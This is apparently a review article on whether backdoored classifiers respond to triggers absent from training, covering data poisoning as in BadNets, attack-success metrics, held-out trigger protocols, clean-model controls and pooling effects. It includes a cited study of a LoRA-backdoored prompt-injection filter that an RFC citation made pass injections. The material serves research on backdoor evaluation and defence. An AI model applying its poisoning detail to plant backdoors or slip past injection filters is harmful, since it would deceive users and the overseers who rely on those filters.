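# Do backdoored models respond to triggers they were never trained on?

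## Backdoors, triggers and three things a model might learn

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works as expected on ordinary inputs, but gives an output the attacker chose when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Backdoors exist in models for text, audio and other kinds of data, but most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data so that the model learns the backdoor during ordinary training.

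Most studies test the model with the same trigger that the attacker used in training. They don't show how the model responds to a trigger absent from its training data, such as a different shape or the same patch in another corner. The backdoor is narrow if the model doesn't respond to the unfamiliar trigger. If it does respond, the backdoor is wider than the poisoned data suggests, and blocking the original trigger will not disable it.

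*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from two older attacks that resemble them. An adversarial example is an input with a small, computed change that fools a model nobody has tampered with. Conventional data poisoning tampers with training to lower the model's overall accuracy, which a user can notice. The universal adversarial patch, a computed pattern that fools a clean model on many different images, is a borderline case that Gao and colleagues call a "ghost" backdoor. Such patches complicate any claim about unseen triggers, because a new pattern that makes a backdoored model assign images to the attacker's class might have done the same to a model with no backdoor.

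### How poisoning plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put backdoors in a network that classified handwritten digits, using a standard set of grey images 28 pixels square. They copied randomly chosen training images and brightened either one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy. They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so clean images wouldn't set off the backdoor. Then they gave the copies false labels, added them to the training set and retrained the network. In one series of runs, they labelled triggered copies of one digit as another digit, and they tried all 90 pairs.

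With the single-pixel trigger, the backdoored network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an untampered network's, and in some runs it was slightly lower. The network failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered test images. A user who tested it only on clean images would have had no reason to reject it.

The network learns the backdoor through ordinary training, which adjusts its weights to reduce error on every example, including the poisoned ones. The bright corner distinguishes the poisoned copies from the clean originals. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to recognise only the backdoor pixels. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, they found no such filters, but some groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

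A backdoor attack does not require false labels. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish "dirty-label" poisoning, as in the digit example, from "clean-label" poisoning, in which the altered images keep plausible labels and the attacker targets the model's internal features instead.

The target class is the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered, or $k/N$ for $k$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, used rates from 0.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that means 50 to 5,000 altered images. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) instead divides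 poisoned examples by clean ones. This makes little difference at low rates, but 5,000 poisoned images among 45,000 clean ones would be a rate of 11.1% rather than 10%.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, count only images that do not already belong to that class:

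$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[\, f(T(x)) = t \;\middle|\; y \neq t \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a test image, $y$ its true class, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger, $f$ the model and $t$ the target class. The condition on the right excludes images that already belong to the target class. Abbasi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both omit it from their definitions. Without it, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score an ASR of 10% on a balanced ten-class test set, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. This matters little for a trigger that works 99% of the time, but it may account for most of the result for an unseen trigger that works 15% of the time.

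ASR is also measured for a particular $T$. A model can score 100% on the trained trigger and near 0% on a slightly different one. Researchers call this drop the generalisation gap.

### Exact pattern, neighbourhood or rule

Gu and colleagues define a trigger as a property of inputs, expressed as a function that returns 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it does not. The attacker has such a property in mind, but the training data contain only examples of it. Suppose the attacker stamps a white square, three pixels wide, in the bottom right corner of 500 images. The model could learn to respond to those nine pixels at those coordinates, to something bright near the corner, to a small square anywhere, or to any foreign object. The training images and their labels fit all four equally well. Which one the model learns depends on the architecture and the training procedure, and the attacker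 may not know the outcome.

Three hypotheses cover what a backdoored model might learn about its trigger. The exact-pattern hypothesis is that the model has stored the trigger as it appeared in training, so the trigger stops working after any real change. The neighbourhood hypothesis is that the model responds to anything similar enough to a trained trigger, but more weakly as the difference grows. The rule hypothesis is that the model has learned a property shared by a family of triggers, and responds even to members that look nothing like those in its training data.

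The simplest answers don't fully explain an early experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a three-by-three-pixel black-and-grey square as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut ASR from 100% to below 50%, which suggests that the model had stored the exact pattern. But making the grey pixels much brighter did not lower ASR, while making them only slightly darker cut it sharply.

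The answer also depends on what "similar" means, because two triggers can be close in their pixels or in the model's representation, the vector of internal activations by which it encodes an input. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lilith* that a new trigger works if the model encodes triggered images near the region that the trained trigger occupies, and that pixel similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) offers similar evidence. After defences had reduced the original trigger to chance level, other small perturbations still activated what the paper calls the "backdoor region". But these perturbations were optimised separately for each image and model, so they show that a search can reach the region, but not that an attacker's next patch would reach it.

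A neighbourhood in representation space can be hard to distinguish from a rule. If a network encodes all small bright squares alike, wherever they sit, then "near the trained trigger" and "any small bright square" pick out the same inputs. Separating the two hypotheses requires triggers that are near the trained ones but break the rule, or that follow the rule but are far from the trained ones. If a model's poisoned images carried solid polygons, a solid disc a few pixels across would be a trigger of the first kind, because it is not a polygon but looks almost the same as an octagon. A long, thin triangle would be the second kind, since it resembles few other polygons. A model that responds to the disc and ignores the triangle has learned a neighbourhood rather than the rule.

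*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found evidence that backdoored text models learned something narrower than the researchers had expected. A small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) carried the backdoor, and the trigger was an eight-token citation of one numbered section in an internet standard. The researchers expected the models to learn the general form, a technical authority followed by a section number, because a small adapter should encode a compact rule more easily than a specific string. They tried 42 candidate prefixes from ten categories, including other standards, other section numbers and changes of case and punctuation, and the results contradicted the broad rule.

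### Four families of triggers

A trigger family is a set of triggers with a common defining property, and that property determines what counts as a new member.

For example, an attacker might train a model with solid triangles, squares and hexagons as triggers for the same target class. A solid pentagon is then an unseen member of the same category.

The triggers in a distribution family are all drawn from the same distribution but need not share any visible feature. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) drew the pixel values of a small patch from a uniform distribution each time they poisoned an image, and placed the patch at one of four locations. At test time they drew new patches in the same way. No two patches look alike, and the chance that a test patch exactly repeats a training patch is negligible. The attack succeeded on 100%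 of triggered images in all three datasets.

Frequency families are based on the fact that any image can be described as a sum of waves. Widely spaced waves form broad areas of light and dark, closely spaced waves form edges and fine texture, and a frequency band is a range of spacings. A trigger in such a family is typically a faint repeating pattern over the whole image. If the training triggers were stripes with several spacings within one band, an unseen trigger from the family would be a pattern with another spacing or direction in the same band.

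In the last family, the unseen trigger is the same patch in a new corner. Wu and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 model backdoored with a patch in the top left corner also responded to the patch in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, this effect disappeared. The top right corner may not have been unseen, though. Training pipelines for small photographs often flip images left to right at random, which moves a top-left patch to the top right. If the CIFAR-10 training did this, the model had been trained on the "new" trigger many times.

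Real triggers can belong to several families at once. Salem and colleagues' patches vary in both content and position, so a failure on a new patch in a new position could come from either change.

### Three tests that share a name

Papers use "generalisation" for experiments that answer different questions.

In a changed-copy test, researchers train a model on a single trigger and then alter that trigger. Li and colleagues did this in their location and brightness experiments. The "Trigger generalization" section of *BackdoorBench* also does this, by moving a patch or changing the strength of a blended image or an added signal. The traffic-sign experiment in *BadNets* includes a small changed-copy test, almost by accident. The researchers digitally added a yellow square to training images, then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled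 the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but no training image contained the trigger in quite that form.

In a new-member test, a model is trained on many triggers from one family and tested on others from that family, as Salem and colleagues did with their random patches. In a cross-family test, the test triggers come from a different family, such as noise after training on polygons. The hypotheses make different predictions for each test.

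| Test | Exact pattern | Neighbourhood | Rule for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed copy of the one trained trigger | No response | Response that fades as the change grows | Response to any change the rule permits |
| New member of a family with many trained members | No response | Response where the new trigger lies near a trained one | Response across the whole family |
| Trigger from a different family | No response | Response only if the model encodes the two alike | No response, unless the rule is broader than the attacker intended |

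A changed-copy test can refute the exact-pattern hypothesis, but it can hardly establish a rule, since a single example fits too many rules. Success in a new-member test is also ambiguous if the training triggers cover the family densely, because every new member then closely resembles one of them, and a model that learned no rule will pass. Cross-family success would be the most surprising of the three results, and it most needs a comparison with a clean model.

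Labels in the literature do not always match this division. Feng and colleagues say they study a family of triggers "absent from victim training", which they distinguish from exact reuse of a trigger and from variety already present in training. But their family consists of bounded variations on the one trained trigger, selected so that a stand-in model encodes them much as it encodes the original. None of the variations appears in training, so the claim of novelty is fair, but the experiment is closer to a changed-copy test with well-chosen changes than to one that switches from polygons to noise.

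The word is also used where no unseen triggers are involved. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports "generality across trigger families" for an attack on world models, which predict how an environment will develop so that a planner can choose actions. The researchers kept the architecture, data and objective fixed and retrained the backdoor for each trigger: a patch, a change of body colour, an overlay, and added noise. All of them worked, provided the model's encoder could tell triggered observations from clean ones. This shows that the attack method can use many kinds of trigger, but retraining for each one cannot show whether a model backdoored with one trigger would respond to another.

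## How success on unseen triggers is measured

Researchers test unseen triggers by training one model and then changing the trigger. They hold back some pictures from training, as in the usual test of a classifier, and hold back some triggers too.

### The held-out protocol

1. Define the family by a property that anyone can check, such as "solid white polygons five to seven pixels wide, in the bottom right corner". Keep colour, size and position within the definition, so that a failure on a new shape can't come from a new position.
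2. Split the members into training triggers and held-out triggers before training anything.
3. Poison the training data with the training triggers only, all with the same target class, and train the model in the ordinary way.
4. Add each held-out trigger to test images from the non-target classes, and record its ASR separately. Use the same images for every trigger, including the trained ones.

The split in step 2 determines how hard the test is. With a random split, each held-out trigger is usually very similar to at least one trained trigger. Holding out a whole region of the family, such as every polygon with more than six sides, makes the test harder.

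Step 4 leaves out images that already belong to the target class, as do *A Robust Attack* (2025) and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026). Keeping them would raise the scores of weak triggers more than those of strong ones, which would make the backdoor look more general than it is. On a balanced ten-class test set where the model still classifies every target-class image correctly, a trigger with a true ASR of 12% would score 0.9 × 12 + 10 = 20.8%, and one with a true ASR of 98% would score 98.2%. The difference between them would shrink from 86 points to 77.4.

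### Seen ASR, unseen ASR, gap and spread

The notation is slightly simplified from Feng and colleagues. Let $\theta$ describe one trigger, and let $\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)$ be its attack success rate on test images from outside the target class.

Feng and colleagues poison the training data with one trigger, the anchor $\theta_A$. At test time they draw triggers from a distribution $Q_{te}$, which sets which triggers count as the family and how much weight each one gets. Four quantities follow:

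$$\mathrm{ASR}_A = \mathrm{ASR}(\theta_A)$$

$$\mathrm{ASR}_F(Q_{te}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q_{te}}\left[\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{TGG}(Q_{te}) = \left[\mathrm{ASR}_A - \mathrm{ASR}_F(Q_{te})\right]_+$$

$$\sigma_F(Q_{te}) = \mathrm{Std}_{\theta \sim Q_{te}}\left[\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)\right]$$

$\mathrm{ASR}_A$ is the seen ASR, averaged over all the training triggers if the attacker used several. $\mathrm{ASR}_F$ is the mean unseen ASR, which for a short list of equally weighted triggers is their average. TGG is the trigger generalisation gap. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so a family that works better than the trained trigger has a gap of zero. The spread, $\sigma_F$, is the standard deviation of ASR across triggers. It is large when a few triggers work and the rest fail.

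The gap is hard to interpret without the ASR on seen triggers. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the poisoned model was a filter for prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The trigger, a citation of an internet standard (an RFC), made the filter pass injections as harmless. The held-out triggers cited other RFCs or other sections. The last column below is the difference between the previous two.

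| Poisoned examples | ASR, trained citation | Mean ASR, new RFC citations | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 15 | 25% | 16% | 9 |
| 20 | 53% | 26% | 27 |
| 25 | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| 50 | 100% | 96% | 4 |

With five poisoned examples, the gap is a perfect zero because the model has no backdoor. The gap is almost the same with 15 examples as with 25, although the model trained with 15 rarely responds to any trigger and the model trained with 25 responds to nearly all the new citations.

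Each row comes from a single trained model, and results can vary widely between training runs. Across three runs with 22 poisoned examples and different random seeds, the ASR of the trained citation averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 22 points. $\sigma_F$ does not capture this variation, since it compares triggers on one model. It also does not separate real differences between triggers from the noise of a small test set. The filter's test set had 60 injection prompts, so the measured ASR of a trigger that works half the time has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is enough to account for small differences between triggers.

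### Controls

Researchers train a second model with the same architecture and data but no poisoned examples, and test it on the same triggered images. Its attack success rate (ASR) is how often the triggers would succeed without a backdoor.

A fixed patch usually has a success rate near zero on an unpoisoned model. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports attack success rates of 0.0% and 0.1% for its two unpoisoned image classifiers. Optimised triggers can succeed often even without poisoning. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) used faint perturbations, computed on a stand-in model, to push images towards a chosen class. Depending on the stand-in, they succeeded 41% to 76% of the time on a clean classifier and 82% to 97% of the time on one trained with 1% poisoned data. When the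 stand-in had the same architecture as the classifier, the rates were 75.5% and 96.5%. Poisoning therefore added only 21 points, although the 96.5% on its own would look like the effect of a backdoor.

The clean error rate can't replace the second model as a baseline, because a trigger can change the error rate even of a model that was never poisoned. In the RFC experiment, the unpoisoned filter missed 5 of the 60 injection prompts in their plain form, but only 1 when the trigger, a citation, was placed in front of them.

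One clean model may also be too few. Some ordinarily trained models respond to small patches that nobody planted, called natural backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives examples in image and text models. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of TrojAI, a competition to detect backdoored models, had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Researchers found those triggers by searching for them, and a shape chosen in advance is much less likely to match one by chance. Still, training a handful of clean models with different random seeds takes little extra work and gives a range instead of a single figure.

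Testing the backdoored model on triggers from outside the family helps show whether it learned the family's rule or something broader. Comparison with a clean model shows how much of the response is due to poisoning, but it can't make this distinction, because a model that reacts to any foreign object will pass every test that uses only polygons.

The most informative triggers from outside the family share everything with it except its defining property. For white polygons in a corner, these are white blobs and scribbles of the same size in the same corner. The RFC experiment used citations of other technical authorities with the same kind of section number. On the model with 50 poisoned examples, these scored 17%, compared with 96% for new RFC citations and 3% for random rare phrases. The model therefore responded far more to RFC citations than to other technical citations.

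In a repeat on Llama 3.2 1B, a model from a different developer, the backdoor had unexpectedly become tied to the first word of the trained citation, a lowercase "per". Prefixes that began with this word had a mean ASR of 90%, compared with 5% for the others. One of the successful prefixes was a random phrase meant as a negative control. A test using only RFC citations that began with "per" would have made the model appear to recognize RFCs.

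A different way to look for overly broad backdoors is to change the trained trigger as much as possible while keeping it active. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, call a changed trigger that still works a fuzzy trigger, and they define exclusivity by the largest change that a search can find:

$$\mathrm{Excl} = 1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \delta_{max} \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta_b \rVert_2}\right)^{(t_{max}-t_{min})\sqrt{N}}$$

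Here $\delta_{max}$ is the largest change that leaves the backdoor active, $\delta_b$ is the largest change the pixel range allows, $t_{min}$ and $t_{max}$ are the ends of that range, and $N$ is the number of pixels in the trigger. For a 36-pixel patch with values from 0 to 1, the exponent is 6. A backdoor that tolerates 90% of the possible change then has an exclusivity of $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%. Qiu and colleagues average the result over 100 triggered images. An ordinary BadNets-type patch backdoor with a 6×6-pixel trigger scored close to 0%.

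That figure describes only the most distant working trigger that an optimiser could find, and many nearer ones might fail. The search may also have ended on an adversarial pattern that would fool even a clean model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* raises this problem about attacks optimised only to reach the target class. Testing a fixed list of outside triggers, chosen in advance, gives a better estimate of how often an arbitrary patch works.

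Clean accuracy should be reported alongside this control, because a model that assigns every image to the target class has a 100% attack success rate on both seen and unseen triggers, with no gap between them. *When the World Lies* reports a less extreme case, in which an attack with a very faint trigger still controlled 95% of the system's steps, but the system no longer behaved reliably without the trigger.

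Feng and colleagues require only that the test triggers, $Q_{te}$, exclude the anchor, which is the exact trigger used in training. A patch that differs from the anchor by one grey level in one pixel therefore counts as unseen.

An evaluation should measure how far each held-out trigger is from the nearest trained one and report attack success rate as a function of that distance. The distance must be computed on the triggers as the model received them, after any random flips, crops and resizing. Pixel distance is the obvious measure, but distance between a clean model's representations of the triggers is also useful. The poisoned model's representations may place triggers close together because they activate the backdoor, which would make the check circular.

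Whether a trigger is a near copy also depends on the data. Li, Li and colleagues made a separate, faint trigger for every image and tried each trigger on a different image. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On a set of faces, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%. They suggest that faces resemble one another, which would make the swapped triggers less novel, but they did not measure the resemblance. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses the same swap, which it calls a cross-trigger test, to check that a trigger fails on images it was not made for.

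The RFC experiment had a separate category for near copies of the trained citation, which had altered capitals, spacing or punctuation. On the model with 20 poisoned examples, near copies scored 43% and new RFC citations scored 26%, a difference that a single "unseen" category would have hidden.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An attacker poisons a classifier using three solid polygons as triggers (a triangle, a square and a hexagon), and the seen ASR is 98%. Researchers test five held-out polygons and a set of patches from outside the family (blobs, crosses and scribbles of similar size and brightness). The outside patches have an average ASR of 55%. On a clean model, the ASR is 4% for both groups.

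| Held-out shape | ASR | Difference from outside patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 91% | +36 |
| Octagon | 88% | +33 |
| Rhombus | 84% | +29 |
| Long, thin triangle | 35% | −20 |
| Five-pointed star | 12% | −43 |
| Mean | 62% | +7 |

The mean attack success rate (ASR) on unseen triggers is 62%, so the gap is 36 percentage points. From those two figures alone, a reader might conclude that the model had learned a fairly general rule about polygons that works somewhat less well on new shapes.

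The controls explain most of the 62%. The clean model accounts for 4 points, and another 51 reflect a response that the poisoned model also has to blobs and scribbles. Only the remaining 7 points are specific to polygons. The poisoned model may have learned to respond to any conspicuous patch, with the attacker's choice of polygons making almost no difference.

The individual scores don't fit that reading well. A star is conspicuous, but it does far worse than the average scribble. The three shapes that work are all compact, as are the three trained ones, so the model may be responding to a solid blob of roughly the right size. Individual scores for the outside patches would help test this. If round blobs scored 90% and thin crosses 20%, compactness would explain the results for both groups.

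No held-out shape scores close to the mean. The median is 84% and the spread is 32 points, which indicates that the family has split into triggers that work and triggers that don't. The pentagon's 91% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can test triggers beforehand, while the mean is relevant to someone who has to use whichever trigger comes up.

A curve can show how many triggers reach each attack success rate (ASR), which an average cannot. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that take both pictures and text, plots such a curve for 200 triggers. About 80% of them have an ASR of at least 90%.

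### How broadly to draw the family

If the researchers had defined the invented family as "compact convex polygons", the held-out set would exclude the star, which is not convex, and the thin triangle, which is not compact. With the same model and the same responses, the mean unseen ASR would rise to 88%, the gap would fall from 36 points to 10, and the spread would fall from 32 points to 3.

The same regrouping applies to the RFC figures. With 50 poisoned examples, the gap is 4 points if the family is "RFC citations with a section number". If the family is "citations of any technical authority with a section number", and RFCs and other authorities get equal weight, the mean unseen ASR is about 57% and the gap is about 43 points. Both gaps are correct for their families. The experiment set out to test the wider family, although the narrower one describes what the model learned.

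Feng and colleagues used one trained trigger but drew the test triggers in three different ways, which gave mean attack success rates of 97.1%, 75.0% and 10.1%. They describe the lowest figure as close to chance, which is a little odd because a model that ignored the trigger should score near 0% once images of the target class are removed from the test. A score near 10% on ten classes would mean either that these triggers scrambled the model's predictions or that images of the target class had stayed in the test.

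Because the definition of the family can change the result this much, researchers need to fix it before they see any scores. Otherwise they can shrink the family until only the successes remain, perhaps without noticing. Comparisons between attacks need equally wide families for the same reason. Feng and colleagues used the same set of transformations and the same limit on visible change for every attack they compared, which is fairer than defining a separate family for each one. Researchers need to choose the weights in $Q_{te}$ just as carefully, because the mean for "all polygons" will be high if the generator happens to produce mostly pentagons. Publishing the ASR of every trigger lets other researchers redraw the family and recompute the gap.

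## Experiments that train on one trigger and test a changed one

The simplest way to find out how narrow a backdoor is is to test the model on a changed copy of its trigger. Li and colleagues established this approach in 2020. They described a patch trigger by its location and appearance, and changed one while holding the other fixed. The location is the position of the bottom right pixel of the smallest box that covers the trigger. The appearance is the colours and arrangement of the pixels in that box.

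They write the stamping of a trigger as a weighted mix of two images:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,t$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $t$ is an image of the trigger, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The clean image is unchanged where $\alpha$ is 0, the trigger replaces it where $\alpha$ is 1, and the trigger is translucent at values in between.

### Moving a patch and changing its brightness

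Li and colleagues ran both tests on two standard image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. For the location test, they took the square from the bottom right corner, stamped it at other positions in the test images and mapped the attack success rate (ASR) at each one. Moving the square two or three pixels cut ASR by more than half, even though that distance is less than a tenth of the image's width and a three-pixel square moved two pixels sideways still overlaps its old position.

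For the appearance test, they left the square in its corner and changed its grey value from 128 to other values on a scale from 0 to 255. Only values below 128 lowered ASR. They kept the shape the same for simplicity, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small triangle would have worked in place of the square.

Li and colleagues concluded only that the backdoor is sensitive to the trigger's appearance, but the direction of the effect is more informative. If the model responded to anything close enough to the trained trigger, its response should weaken as the grey level moves away from 128 on either side, but it weakened on only one side.

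*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper by the same group, contains both tests and also reports the effect of transforming the whole image before the model sees it. Mirroring the image moves the patch to the opposite corner, and it cut ASR from 100% to 1.1% on VGG-19 and 0.8% on ResNet-34. An attack whose trigger looks the same in a mirror kept its ASR of about 96% on VGG-19, so mirroring disabled only the backdoors whose trigger it moved or changed. These networks had evidently not trained on mirrored triggers, whereas the CIFAR-10 model in *BackdoorBench* may have.

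Li and colleagues also printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary patch backdoor failed on the photographs, while a version trained on randomly flipped and shrunken poisoned images succeeded. In *BadNets*, a real Post-it note on a stop sign did activate the backdoor, but that network's trigger had already varied in position and size during training, because road signs appear at different places and sizes in its training photographs.

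### How a network keeps or loses a trigger's position

A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, finds patterns by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, over its input. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a feature map, with high values where the pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that detects a small grey square detects it anywhere, and the peak in the feature map moves with the square.

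Suppose a feature map has nine positions, and the filter outputs 1 where it detects the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Map $A$ is the output when the trigger is in the bottom right corner, as in training. Map $B$ is the output when the trigger is moved one step to the left.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter has found the trigger in both maps. Whether the backdoor activates depends on how the network turns the map into a score for the target class. One common design flattens the map, which means writing its nine values in a row, and passes them to a dense layer with a separate weight for each value:

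$$s_{\text{flat}} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9$$

Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the value it multiplies. In every poisoned image $x_9$ is 1 and the other values are 0, so training on these images raises $w_9$ and doesn't change the other eight weights. If $w_9$ reaches 5 while the rest stay at 0, map $A$ scores 5 and map $B$ scores 0.

Global average pooling takes the mean of the map before applying any weight:

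$$s_{\text{pool}} = v\cdot\frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_9}{9}$$

The mean is 1/9 for both maps, so both score 5 when $v = 45$. The backdoor works in either position, although the trigger appeared in only one of them in the training data.

Averaging also weakens the trigger's signal. On a map with 64 positions, a single detection raises the mean by only 1/64, so the network needs a larger weight to react to it, and a few poisoned examples may not be enough to learn one. Max pooling takes the largest value in the map, which is 1 for both $A$ and $B$, so it discards the position without shrinking the signal.

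Mirroring reduced ResNet-34's ASR to 0.8%, although the standard ResNet-34 ends in global average pooling and by this argument should hardly have been affected. Pooling discards position only if the features it averages do not already encode it, and two common properties of deep networks may explain why they did. The layers usually pad the edges of the image with zeros, so a filter deep in the network can respond to "a grey square near the edge" instead of a grey square anywhere. The networks also shrink their feature maps by keeping only some positions, for example every second one, so a shift of one pixel can change which values are kept.

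### Pooling tested on sound, text and images

In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022) built each network in two versions, one with global average pooling and one that flattened its feature map or used dense layers instead. They trained each version with the trigger in one of three positions, then tested it with the trigger in each of the three. They ran every experiment ten times.

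The sound networks recognised short spoken commands, and their trigger was a high tone lasting 0.15 seconds at the beginning, middle or end of the recording. The text networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and their trigger was a meaningless five-word phrase at the beginning, middle or end of the review. The image network classified CIFAR-10 images, and its trigger was an eight-by-eight patch of random pixels in the upper left corner, the centre or the lower right corner.

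| Network | Without average pooling | With average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, large | Trigger works only in its trained position | Trigger works in all three positions |
| Sound, small, 10 commands | Stronger in the trained position | Weaker in the trained position, stronger in others |
| Sound, small, 30 commands | Backdoor can form | No working backdoor, even in the trained position |
| Text, with max pooling | Position makes little difference | Position makes little difference |
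| Text, two other designs | Works best at the start of the review | Almost equal in all positions, but at most 65% |
| Images | At least 90% in the trained position only | Same, with a rise to 33% in three other cases |

The large sound network behaves like the nine-position grid. Changing the end of the network made a backdoor that had worked at only one moment in the recording work at any of the three, with the same poisoned data. An attacker could therefore create the broader backdoor without planning to or knowing about it.

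The pooled version also loses a dense layer, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of pooling. Losing that layer halves the number of trainable weights in the large sound network. In the small one it cuts them by 92%, from 321,962 to 25,962, and the backdoor on 30 commands disappeared. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to the network having too few weights left to learn anything from a handful of poisoned recordings.

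In the text experiments, one design already took the maximum over the whole review, so adding average pooling changed almost nothing, and the trigger's position didn't matter in either version. In the simplest of the other designs, average pooling takes the mean over all 250 words, so a five-word trigger contributes 2% of it. ASR in the two designs that relied on averaging stayed at or below 65%, but rose to 85% when the researchers let training continue after performance on held-out clean reviews began to worsen.

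Images gave the weakest support. With 100 poisoned photographs, or 0.2% of the data, only the trained position reached 90%, and pooling raised three of the other combinations to only 33%. Adding many more poisoned images made no notable difference. Koffas and colleagues suggest that deeper convolutional networks have already discarded spatial information before the pooling layer. That explanation seems inconsistent with the result, because a network that had discarded position would respond to the patch wherever it appeared. The filters seem more likely to have learned the patch together with its surroundings, such as a nearby edge, though the experiment does not test this.

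*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) compared five patch positions across separately trained models. This shows where a backdoor is easy to plant, but not whether it still works when the patch is moved after training.

The exact-pattern hypothesis predicts the effect of moving the trigger fairly well for images, but badly for the large sound network and for text. Whether a model memorises the trigger's position depends partly on its last few layers.

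### Weaker and stronger copies

Li and colleagues trained with a single grey level in their brightness test. Lin, Zhao and colleagues varied the trigger's strength in both training and testing in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (USENIX Security, 2025). They define intensity as the size of the change that a trigger makes to the image. For a patch, this can be its opacity ($\alpha$ in the stamping formula) or its size. For other triggers, it can be the amplitude of an added wave, the degree of JPEG compression or the amount of warping.

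The experiment covers seven attacks with 13 triggers on four image datasets. For each trigger, the researchers trained one model per intensity and tested every model at every intensity. The table shows some of their results for a square patch on CIFAR-10. These models use ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-34, and were trained with 5% of the data poisoned.

| Opacity in training | ASR at 0.2 | at 0.4 | at 0.6 | at 0.8 | at 1.0 |
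|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 20% | 23% | 25% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 11% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 16% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

Scores near 10% mean that the trigger had no effect. Triggers that failed scored around 10% on the ten-class datasets and around 28% to 30% on a face dataset with eight classes of unequal size, which suggests that the test included images already in the target class.

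A model trained on a faint patch also responds to a solid one, but not the other way around. Lin and colleagues call the successes generalisation and the failures overfitting. The failures in the top row have a different cause. The model trained at opacity 0.2 hardly learned the backdoor, so even a stronger test trigger had little effect.

The point at which the backdoor stops working is fairly regular. In the CIFAR-10 results, ASR passes 50% when the test patch is about half as opaque as the trained one. The model trained at 1.0 scored 46% at opacity 0.5, the model trained at 0.8 scored 54% at 0.4, and the model trained at 0.6 scored 43% at 0.3. A classifier would behave this way if it measured how much of the trigger was present and placed its boundary halfway between none and the trained amount:

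$$\text{backdoor active when}\quad \alpha_{\text{test}} > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha_{\text{train}}$$

This is a rough description of one set of results, not a general rule. On handwritten digits, the model trained at opacity 1.0 scored only 22% at opacity 0.5 and reached 50% nearer 0.6. But the description does account for the one-sided effect of brightness that Li and colleagues saw, because everything beyond the boundary counts as a trigger, including patches far stronger than any in training.

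Measurements of neurons fit this account. Lin and colleagues used an existing method to pick out the neurons most involved in the backdoor, then compared their activations on clean and triggered images in models trained at opacities of 0.4 and 1.0. As the test patch became more opaque, the activations on triggered images moved further from those on clean ones. The two groups were harder to separate in the model trained at the higher opacity, so a faint patch produced activations much like those for no patch. The pattern held when the researchers used a different activation function in the networks. This evidence is correlational, since the comparison doesn't show what happens when those neurons are altered directly.

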